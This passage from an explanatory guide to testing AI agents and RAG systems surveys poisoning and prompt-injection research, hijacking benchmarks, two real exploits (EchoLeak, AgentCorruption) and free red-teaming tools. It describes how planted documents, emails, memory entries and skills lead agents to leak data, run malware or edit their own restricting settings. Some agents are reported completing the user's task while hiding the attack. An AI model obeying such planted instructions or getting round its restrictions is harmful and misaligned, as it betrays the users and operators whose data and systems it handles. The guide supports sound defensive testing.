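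They call retrieval the decisive step, which is true of an unaltered command, because an attack that the search never returns cannot succeed. But once the attacker can get a command retrieved for less than a dollar per question, the outcome depends on the second factor, which ranged from zero to about 100% in their own agent tests. Falsehoods are also much easier to get retrieved, because they are naturally about the subject of the question. In the PoisonedRAG experiment, false accounts without any added question still took 48% of the retrieved places on Natural Questions and 99% on HotpotQA, another question set answered from Wikipedia.

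The attacker also needs to know or guess the embedding model. A string tuned on a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's, though strings tuned on OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the eight models tested. Chang and colleagues did not test systems with rerankers or hybrid vector and keyword search. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are several generations old, so the 80% figure is poor evidence about current products.

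### One document against a reasoning model

Song and colleagues focused on the second factor. In their method, an attacking model analyzes how the target sets out its reasoning, then writes a false document that follows the same pattern. If the search misses the document, the attacker rewords it to make it more relevant. If the target reads the document but rejects it, the attacker uses the target's reasoning to find which claim failed and rewrites that part. After at most three rounds, the documents fooled Qwen3 on 71 to 80% of questions across three question sets, even though each was only one of five passages the model read.

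The attacker saw the target's reasoning and the list of retrieved documents after every attempt, and a product that hid either would be harder to attack this way. The planted documents also usually worked less well on models other than the one they were written for. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning does not make a model safe from a persuasive lie, but its success rates were measured with an attacker that could practice on the target.

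### Longer pipelines

Rerankers can sharply reduce the success of older attacks. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two rerankers on ordinary documents only and added them to a simple system running Llama 3. With one of them, the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 73% to 35% and that of planted instructions from 67% to 2%, but that of plain disinformation fell only from 37% to 28%. Part of this protection came from attaching the user's question to every candidate passage before reranking, which cancelled the advantage of passages that already contained it. They then designed an attack for systems with rerankers and found it effective even with a single document, though its strongest version requires access to the reranker.

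Cutting documents into chunks can also break up an attack. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a planted document's similarity score remained in its best chunk. For the PoisonedRAG method, the median was 32% at the smallest chunk size they tried. This probably depends on document length, because the original PoisonedRAG passages were only about 30 words plus a question, which many systems would keep whole. Nie and colleagues also built an attack that accounts for chunking, and it kept 81% of the score.

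Other features of the system also affect the results. *Architecture Matters* (2026) describes a benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defences in which planted texts still worked on more advanced designs, but systems using Anthropic's Claude models were markedly more resistant. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) treats the subject of the document store as the main variable, on the grounds that planted text is harder to detect in some fields. A success rate measured on Wikipedia questions may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for a store of engineering manuals.

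### Planting something in an agent's memory

Agents such as the mail assistant keep notes between sessions, and these notes can work like a document store that the agent writes for itself. An attack through them succeeds only if the agent saves the planted content, recalls it later and acts on it, perhaps days after the hostile email has left its context.

*AgentPoison* (2024) was an early attack on the memories and document stores of agents. Its optimised trigger moves a question into a distinct region of the vector space, where the search finds the planted entries. The attack worked on three kinds of agent, but Dash and colleagues point out that it requires direct access to the memory, which an outsider rarely has. Researchers now usually place the hostile text in something the agent reads during ordinary work and let the agent save it.

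*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete measurement of this kind. It ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. In one example, a supplier's document gives temporary payment details that expire on 30 June. The agent saves the details without the date, and in July it sends money to an obsolete account. On average, the planted content survived in memory in 84% of cases, was later recalled in 76%, influenced a decision in 54% and caused the intended harm in 50%. The largest drop was between recall and decision, so the memory systems themselves filtered out little.

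Repairing a poisoned memory was also difficult. When Chen and colleagues asked the agents to do it, the agents removed or neutralised the harmful content in 86% of cases, but did so without losing legitimate memories in only 56%.

Measuring separately whether an attack gets into memory and whether it affects a later session can show that two attacks fail for opposite reasons. Dash and colleagues tested the agents OpenClaw and Hermes with the same language model. On OpenClaw, a direct command to remember something was saved 18% of the time and affected a later session in 44% of those cases, for an overall success rate of 8%. A command that waited for the user to say something like "yes" was saved 68% of the time but affected a later session in only 14% of those cases, or 9% overall. A stricter rule about what to save would help more against the second attack. Both attacks succeeded far more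 often on Hermes, at 37% and 70% overall, partly because Hermes loads its saved memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw has to search for it.

The effect of planted content also depends on how much else the agent remembers. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one hostile tool result and followed its effects over later tasks in five memory systems, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When they first filled the memory with about 50 harmless sessions, the planted content affected at most 5% of later tasks in any system. In Letta, it affected none, compared with about 15% without the earlier sessions. But because low rates per task can add up, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of runs in Memora, the system with the 5% rate. These results are lower than those of Chen and colleagues partly because the *MemSecBench* cases include a later task chosen to give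 the planted content an opportunity to take effect, while *MemoryDojo* counts every later task.

### What the experiments assume about the attacker

All these tests begin with the hostile text already in place or on its way to the agent. Zou and colleagues justify this for Wikipedia with an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. That estimate does not apply to a company's private files, where the attacker would have to be an employee or get a document past one. Chang and colleagues' hostile email is more realistic because anyone can send one. Chen and colleagues say they do not model how an attacker gains access to an account or session, so their 50% is the risk after the content has reached the agent.

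On the open web, an attacker can publish a page, edit someone else's or control a place in the search results. Luo and colleagues argue that researchers should say which of these a test assumes. Editing a page can be much easier than getting a new one noticed. They describe an attack called WARP that changed about 13 words on one popular page of user-written content. Research agents then retrieved the page in 57 to 76% of runs and cited it in 38 to 51% of reports. Because the page already ranked well, the attacker didn't need to add a special string to get it retrieved.

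Most of the document experiments also give the attacker the question in advance. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 87%, so it usually worked without the exact wording. The attacker still has to predict the subject, and an outsider may not know what a company's staff will ask.

The size of the store probably matters less than how many of its documents compete with the planted one. PoisonedRAG worked among millions of texts, yet 50 harmless sessions greatly weakened the attacks in *MemoryDojo*. Millions of irrelevant documents do not push a planted one out of the top five, but a few relevant ones can. A tester should therefore use a copy of the real store, or at least one with as many honest documents on the target subject. Few published results for commercial products come close to this. None of the 34 studies of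 research agents and related systems that Luo and colleagues reviewed had tested a poisoning attack from start to finish on a commercial product.

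## How do researchers test whether an AI agent can be hijacked?

An agent that reads a planted document may repeat its claims, but it may also send a message, delete a file or run a program. To test whether an outsider can cause such actions, researchers give the agent an ordinary task, place an attacker's instruction in something it will read, and check what it does. Some use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing agents, while others attack real products or run public competitions. Published attack success rates range from under 1% to 100%, largely because researchers count different things.

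### How an instruction becomes an action

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a tool call, and the software around the model, called the harness, carries it out and returns the result to the model. The harness also puts a description of each available tool into the context. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of another tool call.

If a hostile email hijacks the mail assistant, the assistant may open the inbox in the first round, search for the sales figures in the second, email them to the attacker in the third and write the employee's summary in the fourth. The model only writes text, which the harness turns into actions using the employee's permissions.

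An attack that needs several tool calls can fail at any of them, so the tester logs every round to see where it stopped. If the model makes each hostile call with a probability of 0.8, an attack succeeds 64% of the time if it needs two calls and 33% of the time if it needs five. These figures assume the calls are independent, but a model that has made one hostile call may well be more likely to make another.

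### Willison's three-part test

In June 2025 Willison proposed a quick way to tell whether an agent could leak data. An agent is at risk if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out, a combination he called the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can hide instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to fetch the private data and send it out.

A tester can apply this to a list of tools before running any attacks. The mail assistant fails because it can search company files, read mail from strangers and send messages. Removing the sending tool might not be enough, since a mail program that loads outside images can also leak data. The tester also has to consider tools in combination, because a file search and a web browser may each look harmless but together supply all three parts.

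The test covers only theft. An agent that cannot send anything out could still delete a calendar or pay the wrong supplier. The test also doesn't measure how likely an attack is to work. An agent with all three abilities may still resist nearly every attempt, so researchers use benchmarks to measure how often attacks succeed.

### AgentDojo and its three scores

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, is one of the most widely used benchmarks for agent hijacking. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injected tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injected task in the same setting. Version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs, according to *SecOPD* (2026), and 560 of them are in the office workspace.

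In each attacked run, the agent encounters the hostile instruction in a tool result while working on the user's task. A program then checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. *Render Before Reading* (2026) explains that this check requires the right action with the right details, so a payment to the wrong account would not count. The researchers also kept a looser score that included such failed attempts, which is useful because an agent that tries to carry out the attack has been hijacked even if it fails.

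AgentDojo reports three scores:

- Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share it completes when the hostile instruction is present.
- Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which it completes the attacker's task.

An agent can complete both tasks in the same run, so the last two scores can add up to more than 100%.

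An experiment in *CT0* (2026) shows why a tester needs all three. Without protection, an agent completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks, and attackers succeeded in 16 of 64 attacked runs. One guard model cut successful attacks to 4 but also cut completed tasks to 13. Another cut successful attacks to 2 and left 22 tasks completed. A simple pattern-matching text filter would rank first on attack success alone because it stopped every attack, but the agent then finished only 18 of the 64 user tasks under attack, compared with 42 without the filter.

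An agent can also score well by doing very little. *Render Before Reading* found that no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions, but the logs showed that the agent often put off financial tasks whose details were unclear. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification.

### Current results

Recent models resist AgentDojo's standard attacks well. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested several models released in 2026 and found attack success rates of 0 to 2.2% on the first attempt. AgentDojo's injected tasks are unrelated to what the user wants, so the researchers then tried "near-target" attacks, which aim for a wrong result close to the right one. For the mail assistant, this might mean arranging the right meeting on the wrong day.

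| Model | Unrelated goal, one attempt | Unrelated goal, three attempts | Near-target goal, one attempt | Near-target goal, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 4.4% | 13.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 32.2% |

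GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 look equally safe on the standard attacks, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed four times as often as Claude Opus 5 on the near-target attacks. On a separate set of language tasks, attackers got Claude Opus 5 to produce a harmful result only 4.1% of the time but an incorrect one 19.2% of the time. These models seem to have learned to notice out-of-place or dangerous requests, which doesn't help much when the attacker wants something that looks routine.

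The results also depend on the harness. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes an attack on AgentDojo tasks that, under the benchmark's default settings, worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5. The researchers then changed the format in which the model received tool results and adapted the attack to it. With these changes, the injected request worked on both models more than 80% as often as the same request from a real user. A company that builds its own harness should therefore be wary of relying on a score measured in a different one.

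AgentDojo's standard attack is also fixed and has been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train against it. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks instead. Against DeepSeek-v4-Pro protected by a filter, the standard attack never succeeded, while the generated attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time. Agents that use a computer by looking at the screen have also proved more vulnerable to attacks that adapt. In *Conartist* (2026), an attacking program that revised its strategy succeeded 21% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 17% against Claude Haiku 5.5, while the best older method succeeded about 7% and 6% of the time.

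Attack success also depends on how much the user's request leaves for the agent to decide. *AutoDojo* sorted AgentDojo's banking tasks on this basis. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, the attacks succeeded 14% of the time when the user had specified everything and 67% when the user had left the choice of action open. This is hard to fix by training the model, because if an employee tells the mail assistant to do whatever a customer's email asks, the assistant has to take instructions from the email.

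### What newer benchmarks add

Most AgentDojo tasks are short. *AgentDyn* (2026) found that they take about three steps on average, while two other common benchmarks, InjecAgent and ASB, have one-step tasks. AgentDyn's own tasks are longer and involve more tools and applications. Other new benchmarks spread the attack over time. Each case in *HarnessRisk* (2026), for example, has three successive user messages, so the agent may meet the hostile content only after doing some of the work.

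*AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that reach the agent by different routes. It turns 76 office tasks, each with a folder of files and a document to produce, into 328 attack cases. In each case, the attacker controls exactly one of six sources: the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an installed skill, the agent's memory or a connected tool service. The cases also cover six ways of persuading the agent and nine kinds of harm, including data leaks, destructive actions and lasting changes to the agent's memory.

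Researchers ran every case once on each of 20 combinations of four harnesses (Hermes, OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex) and five models, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none of Anthropic's. Of the 6,560 runs, 68% were unsafe. The agents still completed the user's task in 97% of the unsafe runs, so a user who looked only at the finished document would usually have noticed nothing wrong.

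The 68% is not directly comparable with AgentDojo's figures of around 1%. Zhou and colleagues wrote each attack to fit the task, as a well-informed attacker would, and counted a run as unsafe if the agent attempted something forbidden, even if the attempt failed. Some of their cases also put the hostile text in the user's own message, which is a different threat. But they fixed the attacks in advance, so a persistent attacker who adapted to the agent's behaviour might do better.

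In some runs, the agent may never have encountered the hostile text. Zhou and colleagues therefore also calculated a conditional rate, which leaves out safe runs with no evidence that the agent read the text or defended itself against it. Excluding these runs raised the overall rate to 76%. By this measure, the safest combination of harness and model was OpenClaw with Qwen3.7-Plus, at 58%, and the worst reached 94%. No harness was the safest with every model, so testers should measure the combination they plan to use.

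### Tools and skills as ways in

Developers often connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets one agent use services from many suppliers. An MCP server sends the agent a description of each tool it offers, including what the tool does and what inputs it needs. The harness usually puts these descriptions into the context before the model chooses a tool, so a hostile description can influence an agent that never calls that tool. The server can also include hostile text in the results it returns, just as a web page or email can contain such text.

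A researcher can test whether tool descriptions can steer an agent by connecting their own server, putting a harmless instruction in a tool's description and giving the agent an unrelated task. The researcher should also change the description after the user has approved the server, to see whether the harness detects the change.

A skill is a reusable bundle of instructions, templates and sometimes scripts that an agent uses for a particular job. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, attacks through skills were much more effective than attacks through MCP services. When the attacker hid an instruction among ordinary content, the conditional success rate was 99% through skills and 47% through MCP services. These averages cover different tasks, but a closer comparison supports the same conclusion. Among cases with the same task, method of persuasion and harm, changing only the source changed the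 success rate by an average of 41 percentage points.

The likely reason is that a skill is supposed to contain instructions. An agent can reasonably treat an order in a weather report as suspect, but it installs a skill in order to follow it. Scanners can look for hostile skills before installation, but testers should also run the skills, because the harm may come later. *HarnessSafe* (2026), another benchmark with 328 cases, includes 84 on skills, and 67 of these involve attacks that are delayed or take several stages.

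An injection can also make the agent open one of these routes. *AWS Kiro*, a 2025 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a test of Amazon's coding agent Kiro on the day of its release. Hostile text in something Kiro read could make it edit its own settings, either to approve commands in advance or to add a malicious MCP server. The attacker could then run commands on the developer's computer. The attack worked because the model followed the hostile text and the harness let the agent change the settings meant to restrict it.

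### The study of 18 models

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, produced some of the most alarming figures on agent hijacking. They built three simple agent systems with access to a computer's terminal and tried to get each to install malware that would give an attacker remote control. They tested 18 models:

- OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini
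- Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus
- Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro
- Mistral's Large, Small, Magistral Medium and Devstral
- Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, and a version of DeepSeek-R1

In the first system, the researchers typed the malicious request directly, and 17 of the 18 models ran the malware. Five of the 17 recognised that the request was malicious and ran it anyway. In the second, the researchers used what they called a RAG backdoor, hiding the request in a document that the agent retrieved to answer an innocent user's question. Fifteen models ran the malware, and all 15 still answered the question correctly. In the third, one agent read the document and passed the request to another agent with terminal access. All 18 models ran the malware.

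These percentages are the shares of models that failed at least once. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six prompts on each model and called it vulnerable if any of them worked. If each prompt had an independent 37% chance of working, a model would fail this test 94% of the time. The researchers also kept the hostile text in a single passage to help the search find it, and they gave the agents almost no security instructions beyond a request to work "efficiently and securely".

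The result for peer agents has a further weakness as evidence for Lupinacci and colleagues' conclusion that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. The difference between 83.3% and 100% comes from only three models, and the instructions also changed. The system prompt told the second agent that other agents would call on it to carry out specific operations, so it had some reason to obey. The conclusion may still be right, since Chang and colleagues also found, in their experiment with the Enron mailbox, that GPT-4o was far easier to hijack in a system of several agents than alone.

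The study is good evidence that in mid-2025 a developer could not safely give a model terminal access and rely on its judgement. It is a poor guide to how often attacks succeed today, because newer models have replaced nearly all the ones it tested.

### Two attacks on real products

Benchmarks measure the model and harness in a simulated setting, but a successful attack on a real product usually depends on other parts of the system too. Researchers find such attacks often. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days that July. Two well-documented cases show how much of the damage comes from the model and how much from ordinary security faults.

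Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and files. The team's 2025 article *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* describes an attack that began with an email from an outsider. The email's instructions seemed to address its human reader and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's injection filter let it through. When the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material. It then followed the email's instructions and put some of that material into the web address of an image.

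Microsoft had two more safeguards, and both failed. Copilot's software removed links to outside sites but missed an alternative way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but these included a Microsoft service that could fetch an outside address on request. When the browser loaded the image, the data reached the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft recorded the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, fixed it on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers.

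Zenity Labs, the research team of the security company Zenity, published the second case, AgentCorruption, on 8 October 2026. It concerned Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running agents. According to the security company BeyondTrust, AgentCore gives each agent temporary credentials through an internal service, much as AWS does for its ordinary cloud servers. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Zenity researchers built a simple agent that could make web requests, and got it to fetch its credentials and send them to their server by asking it to in a chat.

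The credentials also worked outside AgentCore, and the role that AWS attached to agents by default gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. The researchers could download the other agents' source code, read their users' private conversations and retrieve stored keys for outside services. They also added instructions to the agents' long-term memory to fetch new instructions from the attacker before every answer. These entries would remain after the stolen credentials expired, which would happen within hours.

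| Case | Link in the chain | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The injection filter passes the email | Model failure, in the filter |
| EchoLeak | Copilot follows the email's instructions | Model failure |
| EchoLeak | The software misses one way of writing a link | Ordinary coding fault |
| EchoLeak | The browser trusts a service that fetches outside addresses | Ordinary permission fault |
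| AgentCorruption | The agent sends its credentials to a stranger | Model failure |
| AgentCorruption | The agent's tools can reach the credential service | Ordinary isolation fault |
| AgentCorruption | The default role covers every agent in the region | Ordinary permission fault |
| AgentCorruption | Other agents follow instructions planted in their memory | Model failure |

In both cases, an ordinary fix would have prevented most of the harm even if the model had still obeyed the attacker. With a narrower role, the AgentCore attacker would have gained control of one agent instead of all of them. Zenity blamed AWS for the exposed credentials, saying "The isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level". A developer could also easily misapply Willison's test here by overlooking that a public chatbot's credentials are private data, even if the chatbot has no access to customer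 records. In this case, the credentials gave the attacker access to everything else.

AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability and told reporters that the research described "expected and documented behavior". That fairly describes the credential service, which works as cloud developers expect. It is a weaker defence of the default role, because Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, separately found that the role let one agent read another's memory. According to Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore*, AWS now states in its documentation that such automatically created roles are meant for development and testing.

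AWS also changed the product. According to Cornelißen, Zenity reported the credential problem on 25 December 2025 and the problem with the role on 12 January 2026. In February, AWS made the credentials harder to fetch. The role was unchanged when Zenity checked on 22 June, but by 29 September it no longer let one agent call the others or read their private conversations.

Google's agent platform had a problem similar to Amazon's. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* that a single permission to edit one agent could lead to control of every agent in the same project. A tester who has hijacked one agent should therefore find out what its credentials can reach, because that access may matter more than the injection's success rate.

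### Public competitions

Competitions bring in far more attackers than a single research team can employ, and these attackers revise their attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Andy Zou, Maxwell Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 attempts, about 3%, succeeded. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

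Another competition focused on indirect prompt injection and required attackers to hide the hijacking from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, again about 3%. Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

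The averages include attempts by beginners as well as skilled attackers, and early experiments as well as polished attacks, so they probably understate what an expert could do. They are more useful for comparing models, as long as similar people put similar effort into attacking each one. Even the model with the lowest rate would not protect a mailbox that anyone can write to, because an attacker can keep sending emails until one works and then reuse it against other companies.

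## Which testing tools are free, and what does each one do?

A tester who wants to send the mail assistant hundreds of hostile messages, fifty times each, needs a program. Several free ones automate most of this work. NVIDIA's garak has a library of known attacks, Microsoft's PyRIT lets testers build their own, and promptfoo, which OpenAI bought in March 2026, generates attacks for a particular application. All three are open source, so anyone can use and change the code for free. Running them can still cost money, because a test may send thousands of requests to a hosted model and use other models to write the attacks and judge the replies.

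### Four parts in every tool

The tools share a basic design. A source of attacks supplies hostile text, and a connection delivers it to the target, which may be a bare model or a finished product. An evaluator decides whether each attack succeeded, and a report collects the results. In a single-turn test, the tool sends a prompt, scores the reply and moves on to the next. In a multi-turn test, an attacking model uses the reply and its score to write the next message.

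Suppose the tester wants to know whether the mail assistant will reveal its system prompt. The source supplies a request for the prompt, the connection passes the request to the assistant, and the evaluator searches the reply for a phrase from the real prompt. The report might show that the phrase appeared in 3 of 50 replies. To test a hostile email instead, the tester has to change the connection so that it sends the text to the test inbox and then asks the assistant for a summary. The tester also has to change the evaluator, because the sign of a successful attack is now a file in an outside mailbox.

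Each project has its own names for these parts:

| Part | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of attacks | Probes | Datasets and attack strategies | Plugins |
| Connection to the target | Generators | Targets | Providers |
| Evaluator | Detectors | Scorers | Graders |
| Record of results | Report and hit log | Memory database | Web view and reports |

Garak's component names are the easiest to misread. A "generator" is the connection to the target, since the target generates the text. The "evaluators" turn the detectors' results into overall scores.

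### A library of known attacks

Garak needs very little preparation, since the tester names a target and garak runs all its active probes unless the tester selects specific ones. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes, which cover jailbreaks, prompt injection, leaks of training data, false statements and output that could attack the software receiving it. Optional "buffs" paraphrase, translate or encode the prompts before garak sends them.

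By default, garak asks for five replies to each prompt and gives a failure rate for each probe. A result of 840/840 means that all 840 replies to 168 prompts passed. Garak saves the attacks that worked in a separate log.

One of NVIDIA's own examples shows that a newer model can do worse than an older one. The encoding probes hide text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as letters and digits. An old GPT-3 model failed on only two encodings, while ChatGPT was vulnerable to many more, probably because a model has to be able to decode a message before the message can influence it.

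Most of garak's probes send the same attacks to every product, but some newer ones adapt. The Agent Breaker probe, which is off by default, tests agents that have tools. It reads a description of the agent's tools or asks the agent to list them. An attacking model then looks for weaknesses in each tool and tries up to five times to exploit it, starting a new conversation each time and using the results of earlier failures. Another probe attempts a jailbreak over several turns. Webster's *Promptfoo vs Garak* describes garak as focused on single-turn replies, which is no longer accurate.

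Agent Breaker attacks an agent by talking to it, so it imitates a malicious user better than it imitates a stranger who sends an email. It also judges success from the conversation, so if the mail assistant claimed to have sent a file, the tester would still need to check the outside mailbox.

### Attacks that the tester builds

PyRIT began in 2022 as a set of scripts that Microsoft's red team used. It now has a Python framework, a command-line scanner and a browser interface for manual testing, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT*. The scanner runs ready-made scenarios, each of which combines attack strategies, datasets and scoring. Testers who use the Python framework choose these parts separately and can replace any of them.

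A tester using PyRIT could start with a list of forbidden requests, translate them into another language, and use the Crescendo strategy, which begins with harmless questions and escalates gradually. Another strategy, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, has an attacking model write several versions of a prompt, drop the unpromising ones and develop the rest. PyRIT keeps every conversation and score in a database. It can test a model through its provider's interface, or a finished application by controlling a web browser.

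PyRIT can also plant the hostile text in outside content. In Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection Attack (XPIA) via a website*, the test uploads a web page for an agent to summarise, with a jailbreak prompt in it. Microsoft says a tester could instead email the prompt to a system that summarises mail. Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA)* demonstrates a RAG attack on a fictional "AI Recruiter", which compares applicants' CVs with job requirements.

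The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026) found PyRIT strong at multi-turn conversations but weaker at testing agents, because it scored what an agent wrote and could not observe its tool calls. If the mail assistant forwarded a file and wrote an innocent summary, PyRIT would have nothing suspicious to score. A tester can fix this by writing a custom scorer that checks the outside mailbox, which takes some programming.

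The alliance also found PyRIT hard for beginners, partly because many models refuse to write attacks and the tester has to find one that will. Some of its other complaints seem out of date. It said PyRIT had built-in connections only to Azure, OpenAI and generic web addresses, but version 1.2.1, current in December 2026, also connects to Anthropic, Google Gemini, Amazon Bedrock and others.

In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, a companion to PyRIT. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) explains that PyRIT is mainly for security researchers examining a finished system, while RAMPART is for engineers still building one. Engineers write attacks as ordinary tests in pytest, a common Python testing tool, and connect each test to the agent through a small piece of code called an adapter. A company can run the tests automatically whenever someone changes the agent, which is called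 continuous integration.

RAMPART's most mature tests are for indirect prompt injection, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Open Sources AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026). Microsoft's *XPIA* describes a test that plants hostile content in an inbox, document store or file system, waits until the content is ready, and triggers the agent to read it. If the agent then follows the planted instruction by calling a tool, leaking data or running a command, the test marks the result "UNSAFE". This test is very similar to the first one in the mail assistant's plan.

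### Attacks written for one application

To use Promptfoo, the tester describes the application in a configuration file. Promptfoo then uses a language model to generate attacks that fit the description and the system prompt, thousands of them if the tester wants. Webster gives the example of a chatbot for a personnel department. Promptfoo might generate attacks that a fixed library is unlikely to contain, such as a request for every engineer's salary, or a message from someone who claims to be the chief executive and demands the records of dismissed staff.

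Promptfoo has separate tests for RAG systems, which cover commands in retrieved text, corrupted documents and access to files beyond the user's permissions. Its tests for agents include multi-turn escalation, memory poisoning and tampering with the values sent to tools. Developers can run Promptfoo in continuous integration. Webster says teams often run a few tests on each proposed code change and a full scan overnight.

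The quality of the generated attacks depends on the description. If the mail assistant's developer forgets to mention that the assistant keeps notes between sessions, promptfoo may not generate an attack on its memory. The tester also has to choose how the attacks reach the assistant. By default they would arrive as messages from an employee, but promptfoo can connect through a Python script, which the tester could write to put each attack in an email first.

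The free version of Promptfoo runs on the tester's own computer. Testing a hosted model sends prompts to that model's provider, even though Promptfoo says prompts never leave the machine. The paid edition adds shared dashboards, installation on a company's own infrastructure, single sign-on and professional support.

### What did OpenAI's purchase of promptfoo change?

OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase on 9 March and said it would build promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. Automated tests for prompt injection, data leaks and tool misuse would become a standard part of Frontier. By 16 March, Promptfoo was telling users it had joined OpenAI. The terms were not disclosed, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*.

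In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promised to maintain the free, open-source version of Promptfoo and to keep supporting many companies' models. They said more than 350,000 developers had used it, with 130,000 active each month. The company had only 23 employees. In April the project still had its permissive MIT licence and supported models from OpenAI's competitors.

Neither company said how many people would work on the free version, or whether it would get the same new features as Frontier. Promptfoo already had to choose which features to put in its free and paid editions, but OpenAI now has a much larger product to favour. OpenAI also has a possible conflict of interest, because companies use promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with those of its rivals. Despite the promise to support many providers, it is still unclear who will check that the tests remain fair to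 them.

The open-source licence gives users some protection against both problems. Anyone can inspect the code, and if OpenAI neglected it, other developers could maintain their own copy. But they would have to replace the work of a full-time team, and attack tools need frequent updates.

### How the other tools compare

DeepTeam, from the company Confident AI, uses a model to write attacks for each test. Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework* lists more than 50 types of vulnerability and more than 20 attack methods, five of them multi-turn. A language model judges each reply and marks it pass or fail, with reasons. DeepTeam also includes seven guardrails, which are filters that a developer can put around the finished product.

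DeepTeam's makers say testers don't need to describe the system because malicious users won't either. This makes the tool quick to start, but the reasoning doesn't fit a determined attacker, who will try to learn what a product can do before attacking it. In the basic setup, the developer supplies a function that takes text and returns text. As with PyRIT, a tester who wants to know what an agent did has to look beyond its reply.

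Giskard is an open-source Python library from a French company of the same name. Version 2 could generate questions from a RAG system's documents and use the answers to identify the faulty component. This tests the system's quality more than its resistance to attack. Meta's CyberSecEval is a set of benchmarks for models. The first version measured whether models write insecure code or help with cyberattacks, and later versions added prompt injection. The benchmarks can help a company choose a model, but they don't account for the company's files or permissions.

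The table compares the tools that a tester could point at an application.

| Tool and maker | Licence | What it tests | Turns | RAG and agent coverage | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak, NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | Models and applications, some agents | Mostly single, some multi-turn | Reaches RAG systems through the application; optional probe for agents with tools | Version 0.18.0 current in December 2026 |
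| PyRIT, Microsoft | MIT | Models and applications | Both | Demonstrations of planted web pages and CVs; agents mainly through their replies | Version 1.2.1 current in December 2026 |
| RAMPART, Microsoft | Open source | Agents in development | Set by each test | Plants content in document stores and inboxes; checks agents' actions | Released in May 2026 |
| Promptfoo, OpenAI | MIT | Models, applications and agents | Both | Dedicated tests for both | Active in April 2026, after the purchase |
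| DeepTeam, Confident AI | Apache 2.0 | Models, applications and agents | Both | Hidden instructions in retrieved text; 11 agent categories | Version 1.0.9 current in August 2026 |

The coverage columns list what each project offers a tester. A longer list does not mean that a tool finds more flaws. DeepTeam counts types of vulnerability and garak counts probes, so their totals cannot be compared.

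### Scanners for skills and tool servers

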